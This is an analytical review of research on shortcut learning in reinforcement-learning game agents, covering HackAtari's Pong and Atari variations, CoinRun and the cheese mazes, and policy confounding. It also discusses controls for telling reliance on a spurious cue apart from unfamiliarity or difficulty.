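In step 2, Gupta and colleagues compare the networks' advantages instead of their raw return estimates. An action's advantage is its value minus a weighted average of the values of all the actions in that situation. Suppose one network predicts a return of 5 for going left and 7 for going right, while another predicts 15 and 17. Their raw estimates differ by 10, but both networks rate right above left by the same amount. Their advantages are identical here, so this transition gets a score of zero.

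They tried scoring the action in the recording and the action the agent would choose. As an alternative to disagreement, they sampled by temporal-difference error, which is the gap between a network's estimate and the reward that follows plus its estimate for the next situation. Every comparison, including those with uniform sampling, used the same number of networks, so a larger ensemble can't explain the results.

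Active sampling changes the dose the agent trains on without changing the dose in the dataset. Suppose counterexamples make up 3.2% of the transitions and score ten times as high as the rest. The agent will then draw them about 25% of the time:

(0.032 × 10) / (0.032 × 10 + 0.968 × 1) ≈ 0.25

The traffic grid provides some direct evidence that the scores identify the right transitions. After one epoch, the steps where the recorded agent closed a gap despite the yellow tile ranked around the 98th percentile for disagreement. Gupta and colleagues showed this for only one kind of counterexample, so it isn't clear how well the scores identify the much rarer red lights at the front of the queue.

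### Faster learning or a better agent?

Active sampling could help an agent reach the same policy sooner, or it could lead to a policy that uniform sampling never finds. Gupta and colleagues' three tasks gave different answers:

| Task | Speed | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | Half as many training steps as uniform sampling | Similar reward on random goals |
| Traffic-World | About as fast as uniform sampling without the misleading tile | Uniform sampling eventually caught up |
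| Enduro | Faster than uniform sampling | Best reward about 40% higher |

According to the figure caption for Maze, active sampling earned a higher reward on random goals, but according to the main text, the final rewards were similar. Both could be true if the actively trained agents were ahead for much of training and the others caught up. Disagreement-based sampling reached uniform sampling's best score in fewer steps and less wall-clock time, even including the time spent scoring the dataset.

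In Traffic-World, sampling by disagreement found good solutions quickly. Sampling by temporal-difference error was less reliable, with some training runs succeeding very early and others doing much worse.

The only evidence for a better final policy comes from Enduro, where the counterexamples are frames in which the recorded player changes action, rather than whole episodes. With only 70% of the recordings, the active methods scored between 810 and 850, compared with 660 for uniform sampling on the full set.

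Gupta and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is unlikely to fix causal confusion if the mix stays skewed. Their results support the weaker claim that choosing the data better helps more than adding data. With uniform sampling, more data still raised the result from 470 on the smallest subset to 660 on the full set.

It's also uncertain how much of the Enduro gain came from weakening the shortcut. The comparison included a uniformly sampled agent trained without the printed number, but no actively sampled one. Active sampling might have raised the score on the ordinary screen too, so some of the 40% could be a general improvement. Training with both sampling methods on both versions of the screen would separate the two effects.

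In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained an ensemble of 3 networks and an ensemble of 10 on identical transitions, selected using the disagreement within one ensemble or the other. Both ensembles learned faster when the selection was based on the larger ensemble's disagreement. Larger ensembles usually give better estimates of uncertainty, so this suggests that the quality of the disagreement scores affects learning speed. The difference in speed shrank when both ensembles had more uniform training first.

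Active sampling has practical weaknesses too. Rescoring only the transitions the agent has just used takes less computation, but in Enduro it doubled the number of updates needed to reach the best reward. Training repeatedly on the same few transitions sometimes made the value estimates for neighboring steps grow uncontrollably. Scoring whole episodes instead of single steps made training more stable. In a game with random rewards, a transition can have a high temporal-difference error because its outcome is unpredictable, even if it provides no evidence about a shortcut.

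### Why no percentage is safe everywhere

A counterexample rate of 2% helped a lot in CoinRun but was far too low for ordinary training in Cheese in the Corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also shifted the threshold within a single game by changing something other than the counterexample rate.

Longer training somewhat lowered the rate of counterexamples that agents needed. In Cheese on a Dish, agents given ordinary training at α = 0.001 still chased the dish after 200 million steps, but they gradually improved with further training. At lower rates, even after 1,500 million steps, they didn't perform as well as agents trained with most regret methods did after 200 million. The regret methods are therefore unlikely to have done better only because they played more levels.

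The longer runs don't show whether an agent needs a certain rate or a certain number of counterexamples. At α = 0.0001, a run of 1,500 million steps would include about 1,200 counterexamples. That is fewer than the 1,600 or so in a run of 200 million steps at α = 0.001, which weren't enough either. Researchers could test this by training agents with different rates of counterexamples until each agent had seen the same number.

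The cue's prominence had a larger effect. The agent's observation in Cheese on a Dish consists of several grids. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added the copies to make the dish easier to learn from. When they marked the dish in only one grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even at low counterexample rates. Extra copies made ordinary training much more likely to fail but hardly affected the regret methods. The 1% threshold for this game therefore depends partly on the use of six copies.

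It also matters how different the counterexamples are from the levels where the shortcut works. In another version of Cheese in the Corner, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a small square around the corner, while the test put it anywhere. Agents given ordinary training scored poorly for every size of square tested. The regret methods still found these milder counterexamples and trained on them more often, but this led to the right behavior only in some cases. An agent that has seen cheese two cells from the corner has evidence against "go to the exact corner", but little evidence about cheese on the far side of the maze.

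## Do game-playing agents take shortcuts that nobody planted?

In the experiments on counterexample rates, researchers knew which cue might mislead the agent because they had planted it. An unmodified game also contains cues that correlate with reward, and an agent may learn to rely on them. To look for such shortcuts, researchers train an agent on the ordinary game, then alter or remove something in it and test whether the agent still plays well.

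This design leaves training unchanged, so it can show how agents behave in the benchmarks people actually use. But the researcher has to guess which cue an agent relies on, and a change that breaks the cue may also change the game in other ways. The guess is easiest to check in Pong.

### The other paddle in Pong

In Atari Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and a simple program controls the left one. The program moves its paddle toward the ball's height, even while the ball is moving away, so the left paddle is almost always about level with the ball.

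In Pong, an agent could return the ball by tracking the ball or by matching the height of the opponent's paddle on the left. If the ball is at height 120 and the left paddle has followed it to 118, an agent that moves to 118 still hits the ball, because a paddle is several pixels tall. The two rules earn nearly the same reward throughout training, although the left paddle's position has no effect on the ball once the ball is travelling toward the agent.

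Saliency maps don't reveal which rule an agent uses. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which the maps for a PPO agent highlighted the ball and both paddles. An agent that read the ball's height from the opponent's paddle would produce the same map as one that took in everything relevant, so a viewer could mistake the first for the second.

To separate the two rules, the researchers edited the console's memory during play. They found the byte that stores the ball's horizontal speed, which is positive when the ball is moving toward the agent. Their "lazy enemy" variation then works as follows:

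1. While the speed is positive, the variation keeps overwriting the left paddle's height with its previous value, so the paddle stays where it was.
2. When the agent hits the ball back, the speed becomes negative and the left paddle moves as usual.

The ball and the agent's own paddle behave as before. The opponent probably becomes a little easier to beat, because it starts each return from an old position. An agent that watches the ball should do at least as well as before, but an agent that copies the left paddle will wait at the wrong height.

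The table gives each player's points minus the opponent's, which can range from −21 to 21. DQN is a standard method that estimates the return from each action, and M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are variants of it. IMPALA trains a network on play from many copies of a game at once.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
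| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People with little practice | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing badly against an opponent that had become, if anything, weaker. The opponent's movement clearly mattered to them, and this would be explained if they were copying the height of its paddle. But the scores don't show where the agents moved their own paddles. A more direct test would hold the opponent's paddle at a chosen height and record whether the agent moves its paddle to match.

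### Thirty-two variations of 17 games

The lazy enemy is one of more than 224 variations in HackAtari, a collection covering 33 Atari games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 of these games. One passage of their paper mentions 30 variations, but a figure caption gives 32 and the full list has 32 entries, so 30 is probably a mistake.

The agents had trained only on the ordinary games, usually for 200 million frames. The team downloaded most of the agents, already trained, from other researchers, so an unusual training setup is less likely to have caused the results. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version.

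To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of random play and calculate a relative change:

PC = [(M_modified − R_modified) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play. For DQN in Pong, this gives (5.6 − 39.6) / 39.6, or about −86%. A value of −100% means the agent does no better than random play in the modified game.

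Every kind of agent lost performance over the full set of variations. To compare the agents more closely with people, the team chose 15 games with one variation each. IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of these, and the other agents that learned from pixels generally did worse. Across the full set of variations, IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average, because it had started so far above them.

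| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
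| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA's raw score fell sharply in nine of its ten games, but in Bowling it rose from 45 to 62 when only the top two pins were in play. The formula still gives a drop of about 57% for Bowling, because random play scored 63 in the ordinary game and 90 in the modified one.

Space Invaders provides some of the best evidence after Pong. The player shoots at descending aliens from behind protective shields. Moving the shields slightly to the right hardly changes the game, and people often don't notice. But DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 when the shields moved by one pixel, and to 475 when they moved by three. DQN may have been using the shields as landmarks for its shots. PPO's score hardly changed, so not every agent trained on the game has this weakness.

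Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA held up better because of how it collects data and updates its policy. Its network might also have helped. They write in the main text that every other pixel-based agent used an older, simpler network, but in an appendix they write that PPO used an IMPALA-style one. If the appendix is right, the network alone doesn't explain IMPALA's advantage, since PPO did much worse than IMPALA in Pong and Breakout.

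### What happened when people played

Each participant in the human study played one game online. They practiced the ordinary version for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the modified version for 15 minutes. They received £7 and could earn up to £3 more for good scores.

In total, 160 people completed the study. The team then excluded anyone who skipped a phase, had technical trouble or had clearly stopped playing, which left 128 people, or only eight or nine per game. One passage in the paper mentions 134 people without explaining the figure, so 128 is the better number to use for the analysis.

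Human players' average performance rose a lot in 11 games and more modestly in two. It fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change adds police cars but makes each robbery worth more. In Ms. Pac-Man, it fell by about 37%, compared with 87% for IMPALA. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned a safe path that didn't exist in the new maze. The second explanation would mean that people were also relying on something like a shortcut.

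A few features of the study make the human gains look larger or more certain than they are:

- Everyone played the modified game last, so they had more practice by then. A control group playing the ordinary game twice would show how much this helped.
- A sample instruction page tells Freeway players that all cars have stopped. The agents had no such warning.
- With so few players, the averages are imprecise. In Frostbite, the mean rose from 1,373 to 7,540, but the 95% confidence intervals, 167 to 2,834 and 1,369 to 15,306, overlap.

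Modifying a game can also change its scoring. In Asterix, where the player collects objects for points, the average human score rose fifteenfold when the character became Obelix. But the score of random play also rose more than ninefold, so most of the human gain probably came from objects being worth more points. The formula for relative change subtracts the score of random play but doesn't correct for changes in scoring.

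Even so, people's large, clear gains in games such as Freeway, Kangaroo and River Raid make it hard to argue that the changes made those games more difficult for them.

### An easy game can still look strange

Blüml and colleagues mainly argue that if people do as well or better after a change, the change hasn't made the game harder. If an agent does worse after the same change, they conclude that difficulty can't be the cause and that the agent must have been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

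*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier HackAtari paper in which agents trained directly on the variations did as well as agents trained on the original games. This also supports the claim about difficulty, and it is a better control than the human study because it shows that the modified games are not especially hard for a network to learn.

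But ruling out difficulty doesn't prove that an agent used a shortcut, because the agent may have failed because the new picture was unlike anything in its training. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road. Cars never stand still in the ordinary game, so a sensible rule is to wait until the car in front has passed. An agent with that rule would wait forever once the cars stopped, even though it hadn't relied on a spurious feature.

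HackAtari has two Freeway variations in which all the cars are stopped, each with the cars in different places. PPO scored 39 in the first and about 8 in the second, while IMPALA scored 11 in the first and 35 in the second. If each agent had relied on the cars' movement in a simple way, stopping the cars should have affected its score similarly in both variations. The results look more like unpredictable reactions to unfamiliar scenes.

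Similarly, in Breakout, PPO's score fell from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, but rose slightly to 413 when all the blocks did. PPO probably couldn't find the recolored ball or paddle. That is a serious weakness, but an agent has to recognize the ball somehow. Relying on its usual appearance is reasonable, and quite different from inferring the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

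People play the games with knowledge that the agents never had. They know that a boxer is still a boxer after changing color and that a parked car won't run anyone over. Blüml and colleagues don't dispute this. They discuss how people understand physical objects, divide tasks into subgoals and infer what others want. They argue that agents need similar built-in tendencies and that reward alone is not enough to produce an agent that understands its task.

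They also define intelligence narrowly in their paper, as the ability to adapt to structural simplifications that people handle easily. By that definition, an agent fails whether it used a shortcut or was confused by a strange picture. Their data are good evidence that agents fail in this sense. The stronger claim, that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, is convincing for Pong but much less certain for a recolored boxer.

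The people and agents being compared also started from very different scores in the ordinary game. In Boxing with a red player, people scored −1, PPO −1 and IMPALA −3, so they ended up about equally bad. The human result counts as an improvement because people had scored −3 in the ordinary game. Blüml and colleagues avoided professional players because they might do well in any game at first sight. But a beginner with 25 minutes of practice has had little time to form habits. People who had played for months would be a fairer comparison with a fully trained agent.

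### When the usual source of points disappears

In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her child. She earns points for reaching the child, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. With the monkeys and falling coconuts removed, she can climb safely. People scored about five times as much in this version, but the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0.

Blüml and colleagues take this as a sign of misalignment, because the agents put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the child. The agents had not learned to make the climb reliably, but the monkeys were not a spurious feature, because punching them earns points. PPO's original score was more than four times the expert human score of 3,035, which suggests that staying to fight was an excellent way to earn reward.

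Here, the score doesn't match what a person would call the point of the game. An agent that maximizes the score has done what it was trained to do, even if it ignores the child. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was always for reaching the coin, but the agents still ran past it when it was moved.

Seaquest is a similar case. The player commands a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and rescues divers. When the enemies disappeared, agents that had earned their points by shooting had nothing to shoot. PPO, IMPALA and C51 all scored 0, although C51 had averaged 123,623 in the ordinary game. People could switch to rescuing divers, but the agents evidently hadn't learned to do this without enemies to shoot. Their failure doesn't show that they had mistaken something correlated with reward for its cause.

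### Editing the rules instead of the memory

Memory edits can change only what the console stores in memory, and in practice they mostly remove or freeze things. Delfosse and colleagues can replace individual rules in JAXtari, an open-source rewrite of the Atari games. For example, they remove the monkeys from Kangaroo by overriding the single function that controls them.

PPO agents were trained on 15 ordinary JAXtari games for 10 million steps each, or about 40 million frames, which is a fifth of the training in HackAtari. Three agents per game then played the modified versions for 10 episodes each, without further training.

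Performance fell in most combinations of game and modification, and improvements were rare. Delfosse and colleagues also averaged the absolute changes, so that gains and losses couldn't cancel out, and this average was well above zero. In several games, changing only how objects looked was enough to make the agents fail. The study had no human players, so unlike HackAtari, it can't use human scores to rule out that the modified games were simply harder.

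Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalization. Some change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy. Their own catalog contains examples of very different kinds:

| Modification | What it changes | What a lower score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the score digits turn green | Only the picture | The agent was using the digits, or the new color disturbed it |
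| Q*bert: enemies and collectibles swap colors | Only the picture, but misleadingly | The agent identified objects by color, as a person might |
| Kangaroo: touching the bell is fatal | A rule | The agent had no way to know |
| Asteroids: shooting loses points | The reward | The agent still does what its training rewarded |

A lower score in the Asteroids or Kangaroo case would not be evidence of a shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues therefore recommend reporting visual changes, rule changes, reward changes, simplifications and harder versions separately. Their overall averages combine many modifications, so they measure how sensitive the agents are to change in general, not how often the agents rely on spurious features.

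JAXtari's speed may be its most useful feature for this question. A pixel-based PPO agent can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one GPU, so researchers have time to train a control agent on each modified game and check that the game is learnable. They can also vary the suspected cue during training to give the agent counterexamples, then see whether it does better on the modified game.

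### Does it help to show the agent only objects?

If agents pick up irrelevant details from the picture, removing those details might help. OCCAM, the method in the 2025 paper on object-centric attention, finds the objects in each frame, draws a box around each one and blacks out everything outside the boxes. A PPO agent then trains on the masked frames.

The simplest version keeps the objects' normal appearance. Other versions replace each object with a plain white rectangle, shade the rectangles by type of object, or put each type in a separate layer. Blüml and colleagues compared these with an ordinary grayscale picture and with a list of numbers giving each object's position and other properties. They tested all of them in Pong, including a version in which the opponent was hidden:

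| What the agent sees | Ordinary Pong | Lazy enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 21 | −4.4 | not given |
| Objects on a black background | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| White rectangles | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Rectangles shaded by type | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| One layer per type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The list of properties gave the worst results, although it contains the most organized information. In the list, the ball's height and the opponent's height are each a single number, and a network can use either equally easily. An image-processing network detects patterns in small areas of the picture. Blüml and colleagues argue that this favors the ball, because the ball is next to the agent's paddle when they meet. But the agent given the ordinary picture used the same kind of network and still lost, so the preference for nearby patterns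 can't be the whole explanation.

The agents that saw rectangles lost 9 to 13 points when the opponent froze but none when it vanished. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain this, since a screen with no opponent is at least as unusual as one with a still opponent. More likely, these agents could play by watching the ball, but a visible paddle at the wrong height still sometimes misled them. The results varied a lot between runs, though. With white rectangles, the 95% interval for the lazy enemy ran from −2 to 20.

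Masking also helped when colors changed in other games. In the HackAtari tests, an agent that saw white rectangles scored 96 in Boxing whether or not its boxer turned red, which was almost guaranteed because the rectangles contain no color. Masking helped much less when the rules changed. When all cars were stopped in Freeway, the score of the agents that saw white rectangles fell from 33 to 0, and many ordinary agents also fell to 0.

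Blüml and colleagues found that agents called SCoBots had the smallest overall drop in HackAtari, about 20%. SCoBots choose actions with decision trees based on object properties, and they lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. The team concluded that focusing on objects helps but isn't enough.

Masking can even make agents rely on a new shortcut. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and crashes if it touches the bank. OCCAM's masks hide the river, yet the masked agents scored about 8,000 on the ordinary game, as much as the agent that saw the whole picture. They had presumably learned to infer the banks' positions from the visible objects or the river's usual course. In a variation with a different river, the agent that saw the whole picture scored 6,689, while the masked agents scored between 2,705 and 2,932.

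Delfosse and colleagues describe a 2026 journal version, *Do object channels improve robustness in deep reinforcement learning?*, as combining ordinary pixels with object-based information, which would avoid hiding the river completely. They add that such methods can improve or measure robustness without identifying which assumptions an agent has learned.

### Cues that the agent's own route creates

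In Pong, the position of the opponent's paddle correlates with the ball's because of how the opponent is programmed. An agent's own habits can also create such a correlation, which is called policy confounding. Suau and colleagues demonstrated this with the Frozen T-Maze. They count the timer that guided the Sonic agents as an earlier example, since a timer shows how far an agent has come only if the agent always runs at the same pace.

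Another of their grids, Key2Door, is even simpler. An agent has to collect a key at the left end of a corridor and then open a door at the right end. In training, it always starts near the key. Once it has learned the shortest route, it has the key every time it approaches the door, so it can use the rule "near the door, go right" without checking for the key.

In the test, the agent starts near the door without the key. The correct move is to go left, but an agent with this habit goes right. The corridor, the key and the door are the same as before, and the agent has been near the door before, but it got there by a different route.

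Suau and colleagues define this with a state representation, Φ(s), which is the part of the situation s that the agent's network takes into account. A policy π confounds the representation if, for some situation and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in predictions of what happens next. The left side is the reward that follows in the situations the policy normally visits. On the right, "do" means putting the agent in any situation that matches Φ(s), including ones it would never reach by itself. If Φ(s) contains only the agent's location, moving right from the last square before the door always brings the reward during normal play. If a researcher puts the agent on that square, the outcome depends on whether it has the key.

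Policy confounding can happen even when the agent forgets nothing. In a third grid, called Diversion, the agent can always see its row and column. Its best route stays in the top row, so it learns to ignore the row number. When a sign forces it into the bottom row, it needs that number again and can no longer find its way reliably.

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents on all three grids, with ten random seeds. PPO's scores in the test versions first rose and then fell as it settled on one route, while DQN kept performing well in both versions. PPO learns only from its current policy's latest play, whereas DQN also learns from old experience stored in a replay buffer, including its exploration before it found the best route.

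Further tests support this explanation. In the Frozen T-Maze, a DQN agent that stored 100,000 experiences in its replay buffer did well, but one that stored only the latest 10,000 got worse over time. The agent with the smaller buffer also did well if it kept choosing a random action 10% of the time. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the T-Maze, but it wasn't enough in Key2Door, because random moves near the door seldom take the agent all the way to it without the key.

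It's unclear how much policy confounding contributes to the Atari results. Suau and colleagues built their grids to illustrate the problem and leave open how widespread it is in realistic settings. DQN did well in the grids but as badly as PPO in Pong with a lazy enemy. That makes sense if the cue was the opponent's paddle, because the paddle follows the ball whatever the agent does, so even a replay buffer of varied past play would contain the link between them.

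### Giving rare situations more weight

*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows that the advantage, a standard part of many training methods, can weaken policy confounding. These methods increase the probability of actions in proportion to how well they turned out. Researchers can measure this by the return Q that follows an action, or by the advantage A, which is Q minus the average value V of the situation. They normally use the advantage because it makes the updates less noisy.

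Suau's Theorem 1 rewrites the advantage of taking action a in situation s, for an agent that takes only Φ(s) into account:

A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

P is how often this combination of situation and action occurs among all the cases that look the same to the agent. Q̃ is the average return in the other cases. The first factor approaches zero as a combination becomes more common, so common combinations have less influence on each update.

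Take an agent in Key2Door that considers only its location and always goes right from the last square before the door. Suppose it has the key in 95% of its visits there and earns 1, and lacks the key in 5% and earns 0. Ignoring the small penalty for each step, the weights are:

| Situation | Share of visits | Weight using Q | Weight using the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the key, goes right | 95% | 1 | 0.05 × (1 − 0) = 0.05 |
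| No key, goes right | 5% | 0 | 0.95 × (0 − 1) = −0.95 |

With Q, every successful visit strongly reinforces going right, and failures have no effect. With the advantage, each failure counts 19 times as much as a success and pushes the other way. Successes and failures then have equal total weight, since 95% × 0.05 equals 5% × 0.95. The network can reduce the conflict between them by making its output depend on the key.

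In an infinitely large sample, subtracting V wouldn't change the average update. It helps because real training uses small batches, in which one kind of situation can dominate. Suau tested the idea in three simple environments. Agents trained with Q failed when they had to leave their usual routes, while those trained with the advantage did well. Batch size and the common practice of rescaling advantages within each batch also affected what the agents learned to detect.

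These details may matter because PPO normally uses the advantage already, yet PPO agents still developed bad habits in the earlier grid experiments. The weighting also can't help with situations that never occur in training. If the agent never reaches the door without the key, there are no failures to weight more heavily. The same is true of a Pong agent whose opponent never stops following the ball.

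## When does a fall in score prove reliance on a shortcut?

An agent's score can fall after a researcher breaks a cue even if the agent never used the cue. The Freeway agents that failed among parked cars, for instance, may have reacted badly to a scene unlike any in their training. A convincing test has to deal with four rival explanations:

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that points to a shortcut |
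|---|---|---|
| The altered picture is unfamiliar | Change something equally visible that never predicted reward | The score hardly changes |
| The altered task is harder | Test an agent that trained without the correlation | The control agent still does well |
| The agent has lost its general competence | Record where the agent goes as well as its score | It still finds its way, but to the cue |
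| Training stopped at an unlucky point | Test saved copies of the network from throughout training | The drop appears in most of them |

### Unfamiliar pictures

A small change can ruin an agent's play without involving a misleading cue. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) studied this in a version of Amidar rebuilt to be editable. In this Atari game, the player earns points by walking along line segments while five enemies patrol the board. Filling in one segment before the start cut a trained agent's reward to roughly a tenth of its usual level, even though the agent had slightly less left to do.

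After Witty and colleagues filled in segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often finished an episode without crossing a single segment. It had lost competence rather than pursued a different goal. They also compared activity in the network's last layer with its activity during training. The altered levels with the worst scores produced the activity farthest from any in training, so the agent probably failed because those levels were too unfamiliar.

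A researcher can estimate how much of a drop comes from unfamiliarity by changing something that is as visible as the cue but never predicted anything useful. Suppose every blue-door training room also has a blue left wall and a grey right wall, wherever the goal is. Swapping the wall colors makes the image about as unfamiliar as swapping the door colors. If the agent fails after either swap, its failures are weak evidence that it was following the blue door. If it fails only after the door swap, unfamiliarity is a poor explanation.

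### Harder levels

Witty and colleagues trained a new agent on each altered version of Amidar to check whether the changes made the game too difficult. These agents earned 94% of the original agent's usual reward with an extra segment, 90% with random starting positions, 77% with filled segments and 74% with a shifted enemy. Since an agent can learn to play these versions well, difficulty can't explain why the original agent did so badly in some of them.

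The fifth fresh agent, trained with one to four enemies removed, earned only 14%. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so this agent probably trained badly. Control agents also need several training runs, because a researcher who trusted this one would wrongly conclude that the altered game was almost unplayable.

Gajcin and Dusparic built this kind of control into their test for causal confusion. Besides the traffic task, they used a taxi game in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. They added a passenger description that correlated with the destination, and trained one policy to rely on it. They trained a second network to play with different sets of features by hiding some of its inputs in each training episode.

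The test detects confusion only if the original policy fails in an altered situation and a policy with a different set of features succeeds there. It examined 16 important situations and found confusion in four, all of them at the destination with the passenger still in the taxi. It found none at the pick-up points, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

In simple games, researchers can calculate the best possible return instead of using a control agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured regret with a shortest-path method that gives this return for each cheese maze. Comparing the agent's return with the best possible one on each level avoids penalizing the agent for a long route or unreachable cheese.

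A level can also be hard because its objects are hard to see. Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, separated this difficulty from others by training new agents on altered Procgen games. Some agents saw the ordinary picture, while others saw a simplified one with each type of object clearly marked. To make learning harder without changing the best strategy, they gave each reward only with probability p but multiplied it by 1/p.

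Compared with the other games, CoinRun was hard to perceive but easy to learn, and Maze was hard in both ways. So when an agent goes past a coin or a piece of cheese, it's worth checking that a similar network can learn to detect the object at all. The full study took about 450 training runs and more than 10,000 GPU hours, but a check on one game would need far less.

### Lost skills and unlucky stopping points

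An agent that still plays competently in the altered levels is better evidence of a shortcut than one that gets stuck. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents in the training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, but counted missed coins in levels where the coin was placed randomly. An agent that rarely dies in ordinary levels might die more often in altered ones, so it would be safer to count all three in the same episodes.

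In their object-choice mazes, Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached the first object, the second, or neither within 200 steps for each pair of objects. Often reaching neither would suggest that the agent had lost competence.

It matters when training stops, because an agent can get worse on altered levels while its training reward still improves. Witty and colleagues saved copies of their agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions, before its training reward leveled off at about 50 million actions. The earlier copies did slightly better on the altered games. Gupta and colleagues tested their offline agents after every epoch for a similar reason.

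Reporting only the best of many copies would exaggerate the result, as choosing Enduro from 20 games probably did. A researcher can avoid this by using one set of distinguishing levels to choose the best copy and a different set to measure the score they report.

### Comparing two drops

A researcher can combine the main test with the difficulty control in one formula. Let A be the score of the agent that trained with the cue and B the score of the control agent:

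reliance = (A_intact − A_broken) − (B_intact − B_broken)

"Intact" refers to levels where the cue still goes along with the goal, and "broken" to levels where it doesn't. Here is an example with invented numbers for a cheese maze:

| Agent | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with cheese in the corner | 96% | 40% | 56 points |
| Trained with cheese anywhere | 94% | 84% | 10 points |

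The control agent's drop suggests that mazes with the cheese elsewhere are somewhat harder, perhaps because the routes are longer. Subtracting this 10-point drop from 56 leaves 46 points.

This doesn't remove the effect of unfamiliarity, since the control agent has seen cheese all over the maze and the first agent hasn't. Suppose every training maze also contains a useless bell in the bottom right corner, and moving the bell lowers the first agent's score by 6 points. If the effects add up, subtracting those 6 points leaves about 40 points of the original fall.

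The difference between the two drops is less precise than either drop alone. If each drop has a standard error of 5 points, the difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. A difference of 46 points is still clear, but one of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

The formula can also mislead if the two agents start from different scores. Suppose the cue-trained agent falls from 60% to 30% and the control agent from 90% to 45%. Both have lost half their successes, but the formula gives 30 − 45 = −15 points, as if the cue had protected the first agent. Researchers should decide before seeing the results whether to measure each fall in percentage points or as a share of the starting score, and they should publish all four scores.

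The formula also leaves out where the agent went, so the researcher still has to record that separately.

### Coins collected by accident

A shortcut seldom reduces the score to zero in CoinRun, because an agent that only runs right often bumps into the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in a random place, and it collected 59.13% of the coins. A simple baseline that ignored the coin collected 55.50%, so the agent's score doesn't show that it usually went for the coin.

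To correct for accidental success, one can calculate the share of the baseline's misses that the agent avoided:

(0.5913 − 0.5550) / (1 − 0.5550) = 0.0363 / 0.4450 ≈ 8%

The baseline missed 44.5% of the coins, and the standard agent avoided only about one in twelve of those misses.

The meaning of this figure depends on the baseline, which the paper describes in two ways. The main text says the baseline agent randomly cycles between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right, while a figure caption calls it "always go right". The caption is probably shorthand, because an agent that never jumped would struggle to get past the obstacles.

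Even 8% may overstate how much the standard agent pursues the coin. The baseline isn't skilled at avoiding monsters and lava, so it probably covers less of each level than the standard agent does. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the standard agent's extra 3.63 percentage points came only from staying alive and not getting stuck. In their replays, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it.

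Langosco and colleagues' invisible-coin baseline is better for this purpose. The two papers' scores therefore aren't directly comparable. As an invented example, suppose the standard agent would hit an invisible coin in 59.0% of levels. It would then have avoided only (0.5913 − 0.590) / (1 − 0.590), or about 0.3%, of the misses.

Armstrong and colleagues' own method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), did better:

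| Agent | Coins collected | Share of the baseline's misses avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 8% |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% | 22% |
| ACE | 71.70% | 36% |

ACE first learns in levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explores 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and produces two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person looks at sample images and picks the coin. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen reward. The prudent version uses the average of the two rewards, so no person has to choose.

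Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but ACE still missed 28% of the coins. Some of those misses may have been unavoidable, because even an agent that always heads for the coin can die on the way. If an agent trained with randomly placed coins collected 90% of them (another invented figure), a fairer calculation for ACE would be (0.7170 − 0.5550) / (0.90 − 0.5550), or about 47%.

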